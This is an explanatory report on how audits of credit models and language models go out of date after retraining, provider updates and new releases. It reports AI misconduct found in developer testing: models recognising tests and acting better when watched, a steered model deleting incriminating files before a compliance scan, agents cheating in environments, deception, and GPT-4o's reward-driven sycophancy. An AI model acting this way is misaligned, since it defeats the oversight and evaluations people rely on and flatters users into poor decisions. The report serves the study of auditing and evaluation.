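One of their tests used World Health Organization data on life expectancy. They trained networks on the years before 2012, retrained them from scratch on the full dataset, and compared the gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. The gradients changed by an average of 0.295 without weight decay and 0.003 with the strongest setting. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because weight decay flattens the whole function and so shrinks all gradients. But stronger weight decay also kept more of the top five inputs the same on a set of home-loan applications, which flattening alone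 would not do.

Compared with retraining from scratch, fine-tuning cut the change in parameters by more than half, from 3.50 to 1.53, but cut the change in gradients only from 0.150 to 0.122.

The home-loan results also give some idea of how much explanations change. Meyer and colleagues added slight noise to the training data of 9,871 applications with 23 inputs, and retrained from the same starting parameters. According to SHAP, on average 70 per cent of an applicant's top five inputs stayed in the top five with the same sign, but all five did so for only 9 per cent of applicants. The second figure is low largely because the test is strict. If each input had an independent 70 per cent chance of matching, all five would match only 17 per cent of the time. With SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case, all five matched for 90 per cent of applicants.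 Depending on the method, an auditor could therefore report that retraining changed the main reasons for nearly all applicants or for very few.

These tests measured whether attributions stayed the same, not whether applicants who followed advice got their loans. A lender also wouldn't always want the stability the method provides. If borrowers default for new reasons, a model kept close to its predecessor may be slow to reflect them, and if the old model relied on something objectionable, the new one may too.

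Other researchers change the advice instead of the model. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a system that looks for recommendations likely to remain valid for a chosen period. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) points out that advice built to survive one retraining may still fail after a series of small updates and then need revision. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets the standard that matters to applicants, namely that any change that would have earned approval from the old model must also earn it from the updated one.

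More simply, the lender could honour its advice for a fixed period by scoring returning applicants with the version of the model that rejected them. It would need to keep that version and approve some loans that the new one would refuse.

### How often, how much, and to whom it matters

Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of routine refreshes at real organisations and counted how often the model came to rely on different inputs while its accuracy held steady. The experiments changed seeds, added artificial noise or simulated new applicants, and Hemmat and Fatemi changed the training settings. These experiments show that a model's reasons can change while its accuracy holds steady, but not how often this happens in routine refreshes. From the arithmetic, we would expect it in flexible models and wherever several inputs carry the same information.

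The evidence suggests that retraining changes a model's reliance on its main inputs less than its reliance on the others. Ozechi's old explanations kept about three-quarters of their effect on the retrained detectors, and Lin and Wang's reseeded credit models agreed far better on the top input than on the middle of the ranking. An audit finding such as "the score depends mostly on income" will therefore often still hold after retraining. The lender's finding that the score does not depend on postcode is less likely to hold, because a minor input can become influential without displacing the leading ones. Findings that a score does not depend on a particular input are often the ones that matter in a discrimination case.

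There is little evidence of harm. The kidney models flipped decisions only when researchers altered the records, and the speech models were experimental. None of these studies identifies a real patient or borrower who was harmed because retraining changed a model's reasons but not its accuracy. That may be partly because few people could detect such harm. A rejected applicant sees only one version's decision and can't compare it with the previous version's.

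Even when a model's accuracy is stable, a change in its reasons can do harm in at least three situations. The correlation that made two inputs interchangeable may break, as when a hospital reschedules its blood tests. The new reason may be objectionable in itself, as when a postcode stands in for ethnicity. Or someone may have acted on the old explanation. A credit model is exposed to all three risks, but a model that picks who gets a marketing email may avoid them, and a performance test is then probably enough.

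## How long an audit stays true when an outside provider updates the model

An organisation that uses a provider's language model may never hear that the model has changed, unlike a lender that retrains its own credit model. Without that notice, the organisation can't test the new version before release or judge whether the change was material. One answer is to repeat the audit at fixed dates, whether or not the model has changed.

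Fixed dates have practical advantages. The organisation can budget for one audit a year and book an independent auditor in advance, and its developers can't avoid the audit by calling an update minor. Enforcement should also be easy, because an official needs only the date of the last audit to tell whether the next one is overdue.

### New York City's annual audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The enforcing agency's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), adds that employers must notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit.

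The audit compares outcomes across groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the auditor divides 0.4 by 0.5 and reports an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Employers don't have to act on a bad result, according to *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* in the National Law Review. The law doesn't require a causal test either, so an employer can comply without learning which inputs drive the tool's output. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), also in the National Law Review, reports that Illinois has restricted at least one input since January 2026 by banning the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups in AI-assisted employment decisions.

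Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment, and the employer decides whether any of these applies. An outsider therefore can't tell a violation from a lawful exemption, and *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier search that found 13 audit reports, is named for this situation.

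Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. Anyone checking whether a tool had changed since the previous year would have needed a saved copy of the old audit.

Official enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department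 did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits. (They write for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.)

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to monitor the annual requirement but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Enforcement may still get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect a more aggressive department under its new commissioner, though this warning is general and not specific to hiring tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

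None of this is strong evidence against fixed intervals themselves. The city didn't check dates, even though doing so is easy. A rule based on model changes would probably have fared worse, because the department would have had to discover the changes first. But even an employer that complies fully can spend most of the year relying on an audit of a model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn.

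### A causal test repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target*, a November 2026 preprint by Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich, measures how well audit results last. In its venture investment task, a language model reads a short start-up pitch, decides whether to invest, and names an amount in euros. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name, matching pronouns and university vary.

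This is a causal test on the text the model receives. In real applications, Harvard graduates might also have better ideas or write better pitches, so a gap in funding could have several causes. Here the prompts for a Harvard graduate and a University of Utah graduate are identical apart from the university, so any difference in the average answer, beyond chance, comes from that change. In field experiments on hiring, researchers often assign names to CVs at random so that names are not correlated with qualifications. Facchini combined every name with every university, so names and universities are exactly balanced.

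The test doesn't show whether elite graduates deserve more money. No one checked how people perceive the names, which may suggest more than gender and origin.

Facchini combined 36 names, covering both genders and six origin groups, with six universities to create 216 founders. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented elite education, while Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represented non-elite education. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, Facchini submitted each founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

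The first round, in September 2025, covered four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second, exactly a year later, covered the OpenAI model from the first round, a successor from each of the four providers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the third, in October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones. The three rounds totaled 248,400 calls over 13 months.

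Within nine months of the first round, three of the four original models were no longer available. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the hosting service that Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name.

Facchini reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more than founders from the other universities. The amounts had a standard deviation of about 36,000 euros, so d was 0.47. A year later d was 0.37, and five weeks after that it was 0.38. Nearly all the fall came from the American pair, where Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from about 29,300 euros to 17,600. The prompt files from the two years match byte for byte, so a change in wording can't explain the fall.

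The evidence for the fall in this one effect depends on what counts as the sample. The fall is statistically significant after correction for the nine effects that Facchini tested if each call counts as a separate observation (p = 0.029), but not if the 36 names are the sample, which allows for the possibility that other names would have given different results (p = 0.585). A joint test of all nine effects, including those of gender and origin, indicates that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005), but the standard formula for that p-value can give too many false positives with only 36 names.

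The 2025 responses don't include the name of the model that produced them, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month. The comparison therefore depends on saved code that shows which model Facchini requested.

The October repeat gives some idea of the noise. For GPT-4.1 the effect moved by only 0.01 in five weeks, so its fall of 0.10 over the year looks real. But over the same five weeks the effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, though that fall was not significant at the level of names. The effect in GPT-5.6 Sol had varied almost as much within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. One repeat per model is too few to tell how much of this is ordinary variation between runs. An auditor should therefore run the test several times in one week before treating a difference between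 two dates as a change in the model.

### What the successors did

An organisation whose model disappears usually moves to the provider's next one. The table compares each original with its successor:

| Provider | Original and successor | Effect of elite university (d) | Average gap in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37, then 0.34 | 12,966, then 24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42, then 0.41 | 32,141, then 21,051 |
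| DeepSeek | V3.1, V4 Pro | 0.24, then 0.77 | 31,421, then 75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411, Large 2512 | 0.23, then 0.51 | 24,084, then 19,691 |

OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day in September 2026. The other pairs were tested a year apart, so a difference in their results could come from the new model or from some other change during the year.

The two measures give conflicting results for OpenAI and Mistral. The amounts Mistral's new model invests vary much less (the standard deviation fell from 106,000 to 39,000 euros), so d more than doubled even though the gap in euros shrank.

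In the joint test, the overall pattern of effects differed between the models in all four pairs. When the elite-university effect is tested alone, only DeepSeek's change remains significant after correction for all the comparisons. DeepSeek's old model funded about 62 per cent of founders from elite universities and 56 per cent of the others, and gave the elite founders it funded an average of 30,435 euros more than the others it funded. The new model funded about 91 per cent of elite founders and 57 per cent of the others, but the average gap among funded founders fell to 9,403 euros.

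The bias had moved from the amount invested to the decision to invest. If a fund had audited both models by comparing only the amounts that funded founders received, it would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds, while the gap across all founders had more than doubled. The amounts among funded founders are also a poor causal measure, because the model has already used the university to decide whom to fund. A repeat audit should therefore cover every output that affects the applicant, including those in which the first audit found nothing wrong.

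### Version drift, product drift and persistent bias

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. Version drift occurs when the provider changes how it serves a model, for example by adding a safety filter or changing default settings, while the name still refers to the same model. Product drift occurs when the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model that the name referred to. The DeepSeek case is product drift. The change in GPT-4.1 looks like version drift, but Facchini can't rule out that OpenAI quietly put a different model behind the name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that most work on checking hosted models has looked for substitution rather than for drift within one named model.

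The elite-university effect itself persisted. It was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and in October, when six pitches were tested, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini attributes this persistence to the models' similar training data, which record investors' past preference for elite graduates. He concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias even though the evidence about any one model goes out of date. On this theory, called evidence anchoring, an audit can remain useful after a model change if it tests a series of models instead of one.

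That seems right for findings of bias but not for findings of no bias. If every model tested so far favours elite graduates, a fund has good reason to expect the same of the next one. But if five models show no penalty for older founders, the sixth may still have one. Even for the elite-university effect, the size varied from 0.17 to 0.88 between runs in October, so the fund could not learn from a result for the class how much its own model favours elite graduates.

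Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds illustrate it more than they test it. Only the prediction about the six pitches came before its data. Strictly, that prediction failed, since it was meant to hold for every combination of model and pitch.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood in late October 2026. One person classified the passages, with help from a language model.

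| Company | Stated minimum notice for generally available models | Notice for the model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek V3.1: only the removal date is known |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

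OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice specified in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model. The notice periods are in online documentation, which a provider can edit at any time.

Notices also tend to cover only product drift, and they don't always appear where an auditor would look. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog. A September audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash would now describe a different model from the one that answers requests under that name.

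Drift within a model version is harder to date. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will stay the same, but this doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. A customer who waits for a notice before re-auditing would therefore miss many of these changes.

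### Detecting changes from outside

Customers can look for changes themselves. The best-known early attempt is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. According to Facchini, they queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. The work is now mainly of historical interest. The models are long out of date, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, points out that the two versions of each were openly different releases. The comparison therefore showed that a product could change a lot in three months, but not that a fixed version had drifted.

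Repeating a long benchmark every few hours is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test that uses log probabilities, the numbers from which a language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). It works as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this many times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next.
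3. Average the log probability of each token in an earlier and a later set of replies, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two sets at random, many times, to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

A single letter is enough because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's parameters, which affects its answers even to unrelated prompts. On deliberately altered open models, the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a common and cheaper form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

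Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They set a stricter threshold for flagging changes than in the laboratory, to avoid mistaking normal fluctuation for a change, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a model would have a 42 per cent chance of going a year without one, and under annual audits the latest audit would be out of date about a third of the time.

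But Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in OpenAI's 19 models, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. They could have found none by chance even if the true rate were as high as about 0.4 changes per model per year, and their monitoring covered only about the first three months of the year in which Facchini's GPT-4.1 results changed. Still, the finding makes it less likely that OpenAI often alters its fixed versions. Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected models whose parameters are public, where customers might expect the most stability. Two hosting companies declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

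An alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. One of the 37 detected changes was probably a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. The test is therefore best used to decide when to run a causal test. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the models that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned them.

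*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) examines how customers with no special access can detect model changes, and weighs false alarms and missed changes against the cost of queries. Detection is harder if a provider wants to hide a change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites earlier research that concluded software tests alone are unreliable for detecting subtle model substitutions.

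### Practical steps for customers

Facchini recommends that organisations request a fixed, dated version of a model where the provider offers one, and avoid general names that the provider can point to a different version. They should also log both the identifier they requested and the one returned with each response. If the two differ, or the returned identifier changes, the audit may no longer apply. They should keep the exact prompt and scoring rules so that they can rule out a change in their own test.

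A retirement notice, a redirect or a changed identifier should trigger a new audit. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1, which gave a fund using the model three months to choose and test a successor before the shutdown. If the fund audited only once a year and had finished its last audit in September, its next audit would not have been due until eight months after the shutdown.

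These records miss some changes. Claude Fable 5.1's results changed between September and October while the identifier in its responses stayed the same. A short monthly causal test would help detect the larger changes. With 600 calls, a fund could measure the elite-university effect to within about 0.16, which is precise enough to detect a jump like DeepSeek's but not the fall in GPT-4.1. An annual outside audit is still worth keeping for changes that the notices and the monthly test miss.

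An organisation that needs to control when its model changes can download one with public parameters and run it on its own machines, but it then has to maintain the system.

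## What AI laboratories test before release and after further training

Companies that train large language models can test them in ways their customers can't. The companies have the model's parameters, so they can change the activity inside the network and measure how its replies change. They also keep snapshots from different points in training and can run the same test on several of them before release.

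### Intervening inside a network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit calculates a number, called its activity, from the activities in the layer before it. In an internal causal test, the auditor changes some of these activities partway through the calculation, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the new output with the original.

Suppose the lender uses a tiny network with two units. Unit 1 copies the applicant's income. Unit 2 copies the postcode index when the index is positive, and otherwise stays at 0. The score is

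0.6 × unit 1 + 0.4 × unit 2

Ana and Ben both have an income of 1, but Ana's postcode index is 1 and Ben's is −1. The activities are therefore (1, 1) for Ana and (1, 0) for Ben, and the scores are 1 and 0.6. The auditor can intervene on unit 2 as follows:

- *Removal.* Setting unit 2 to 0 lowers Ana's score from 1 to 0.6, so 0.4 of the score depends on that unit.
- *Replacement.* Giving unit 2 the value it had for Ana while the network scores Ben raises Ben's score from 0.6 to 1. The whole gap between the two applicants therefore runs through unit 2.
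- *Steering.* Adding 0.5 to unit 2 raises Ana's score to 1.2, and subtracting 0.5 lowers it to 0.8.

In their experiment on medical advice, Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced values in the new version of the model with those from the old version.

A single unit in a large language model rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers tend to steer along a direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many units. They can find a direction by subtracting the activities after one sentence from those after another. Suppose three units have activities of (2, 3, 1) after a sentence that introduces a fictional scenario, and (2, 1, 0) after the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The direction for "fictional" is the difference, (0, 2, 1). To suppress it on a new prompt where the activities are (1, 4, 2), the researchers subtract the direction and let the network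 continue from (1, 2, 1).

Steering can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which is also a weakness of causal tests on correlated inputs. A strong enough push in any direction will garble the replies, so an auditor needs to compare steering's effect with that of equally strong pushes in random directions.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recognised tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the developer's published report on the new model and its safety tests, describes such a test in detail. During training, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model's replies increasingly mentioned that a scenario looked like a test. A model rarely acts harmfully after writing this, so the good test results might not carry over to real use. Discarding the replies that mentioned a test would not solve the problem, because a model can also recognise a test without mentioning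 it.

The researchers first compared an early snapshot of the model with the final version. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's activity into a small number of active "features" chosen from a very large set. People can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. The researchers then measured which features were more active in the final model than in the snapshot.

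The features that had grown most on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety. Hardly anything had changed on ordinary documents.

A change in activity is only a reason for suspicion, much like a change in attributions. So the researchers suppressed 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests, one at a time. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and four came from subtracting pairs of prompts. They counted misaligned actions, meaning harmful ones that the developer does not want, such as deleting evidence:

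| Scenarios | Replies that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified model | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 temptations to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model plays an assistant at a company and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and during a maintenance window the model could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The unmodified model refused to delete them. After the researchers suppressed the direction for "undergoing testing", it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model had not mentioned a test when it refused, so this case suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour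 even when the model doesn't say it has recognised one.

As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misaligned actions in the temptation scenarios, so it is unlikely that just any intervention of that strength would cause them. The control is less convincing for the four directions derived from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic had not scaled those to the same strength.

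The samples are also small. If a test finds no instances of a behaviour in 100 prompts, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate on similar prompts is below about 3 per cent. The 9 per cent figure is the highest result from 14 directions, so chance may have inflated it. In the sabotage scenarios, the increase was one or a few cases out of 50.

Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition that it was being tested explains part but not all of its improvement over earlier models on some of these tests. Even when this recognition was most effectively suppressed, the final model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the temptation scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. The researchers could not rule out that some of the suppressed directions also carried information about ethics, in which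 case suppressing them would have directly made the model less ethical.

They also repeated the test on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and already misbehaved occasionally. Suppression raised the snapshot's rate of misaligned actions more than it raised the final model's, in some cases to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. An audit of the snapshot alone would have correctly found that recognising tests affects behaviour, but would have overstated the effect in the model Anthropic released.

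Anthropic recommends that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release.

### Repeating the tests on later models

Anthropic has repeated the suppression test on some later models, with different results. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on other tests, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered the innocent explanation that the model may recognise attempts at misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz thought this should be fairly easy to check. He also reported that steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken recognition of them, so the intervention may not have fully suppressed what it was meant to.

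Suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. The website allthings.how reports that Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding when it released the model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppression had usually led to compliance with harmful instructions, and Anthropic had found no evidence of strategic deception. The size and kind of effect in one model did not reliably predict those in the next, which favours repeating the test for each model.

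Frequent releases make this testing difficult. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a near-final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7. According to the review, the assessment was done under time pressure, and questions about the model recognizing tests were still open. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7.

Newer cards also include scores that an automated judge assigns after reading a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, examines these scores for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of that model's audit transcripts, the judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a specific choice the model made. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

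Such a score is not a causal test, because the judge infers that recognising a test influenced a choice, but nobody removes the recognition to see whether the choice changes. Cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition affects behaviour, or in which direction. The 2025 experiment on Sonnet 4.5 did attempt such an estimate. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

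Outsiders can run a cruder version of the test on the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice placed two models in an environment where they could cheat, and added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
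| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

Without the line, the new version cheats less than the old one, but still in a third of runs. Anyone who tested both versions only with the line would conclude that cheating had nearly disappeared. Peralice calls the work tentative. The figures come from one environment and one added line, which the author picked as the most "telling" of the changes in an earlier post.

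Repeating an old test can also be useless if the new version of the model responds to it as a test. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were variations on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, and the model identified them as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

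In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on the company's main behavioural audit, but the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) lists areas where it did worse than Claude Opus 5, such as long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built", as Ryan quotes the company in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

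### Finding faults that researchers planted

Nobody knows the full list of a real model's faults, so it is hard to tell how many an internal audit misses. One solution is to train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether auditors can identify the misbehavior.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a test of this kind to evaluate a new auditing tool. The tool consists of two language models. One turns the internal activity of the audited model into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activity from the description alone. The researchers train both together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

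AI agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents without it. They could succeed even without the data that had made the model misbehave. This matters for outside auditors, who rarely see a company's training data.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers checked the tool's findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Finding a planted fault is probably easier than finding a natural one, because the auditors know that there is something to find.

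### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Most updates to a deployed model get less attention than a new release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and soon afterwards published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains what went wrong.

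The update involved further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

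OpenAI does evaluate the combined model before a launch. For this update it had:

- run automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness
- run safety tests, mostly about malicious users but also about topics such as suicide
- asked experts to spend time talking to the model
- given the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old version

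The automated tests looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, though their work was not yet part of the release process.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update, mainly because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

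The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It measured user approval, among other things, and the update had just trained the model to win that approval, so a sycophantic model should do well in the trial.

A simple causal test on the prompt would probably have caught the fault, without a causal test of the model's internals. OpenAI already knew what to look for, because its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, forbid sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted. To test for sycophancy, OpenAI could, for example, have shown the model 500 flawed business plans twice each, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. Suppose the old version praised 30 per cent of the plans when they were the user's and 25 per cent when they were a stranger's, and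 the new version praised 60 and 30 per cent. The effect of ownership would have risen from 5 points to 30, and with 500 plans each estimate of the effect would have a margin of error of only about 6 points.

An internal test would have required the same foresight, because someone would have had to choose a direction for flattery and decide to measure it. Comparing the internals of the two versions might have helped more, because the features that change most can reveal a change nobody thought to test for. When researchers made such a comparison for Sonnet 4.5, they found that features for factual explanation had grown, which fitted the model's less sycophantic behaviour. However, they had picked the questions for the comparison with sycophancy in mind.

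OpenAI changed its release process afterwards. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations.

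OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. The main problem with re-testing in proportion to the change is that the developer can misjudge how much the change matters, as OpenAI did here. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. It had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so acting on that conclusion would require a great deal of testing.

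### What obliges a laboratory to test again

Large developers have written safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will evaluate and control dangerous models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after it. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and differ in when they require a new assessment.

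Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it also publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Between reports, it often judges a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic wrote no new risk report for that model and skipped some of the manual tests because Mythos was already more capable. Anthropic likewise argued in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed.

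This reasoning works better for abilities than for tendencies. If a stronger model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. But a weaker model may be more likely to deceive its users or obey a harmful instruction, so developers still need to test how it behaves and why. Anthropic reported separately that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties of this kind.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide gradual change. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated an earlier argument that the risk from misalignment is low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reports that the company considered some of the argument's claims weaker and five unchanged, and kept its conclusion. He mostly agrees with the conclusion, but worries that a company can dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. As with the lender's credit model, the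 remedy is to compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

New information can justify a reassessment even without a new model. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the company's approach to the new laws in California and the EU. The EU rules require OpenAI to reconsider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. An update like the one to GPT-4o, which mainly changed the model's manner, might not meet either condition.

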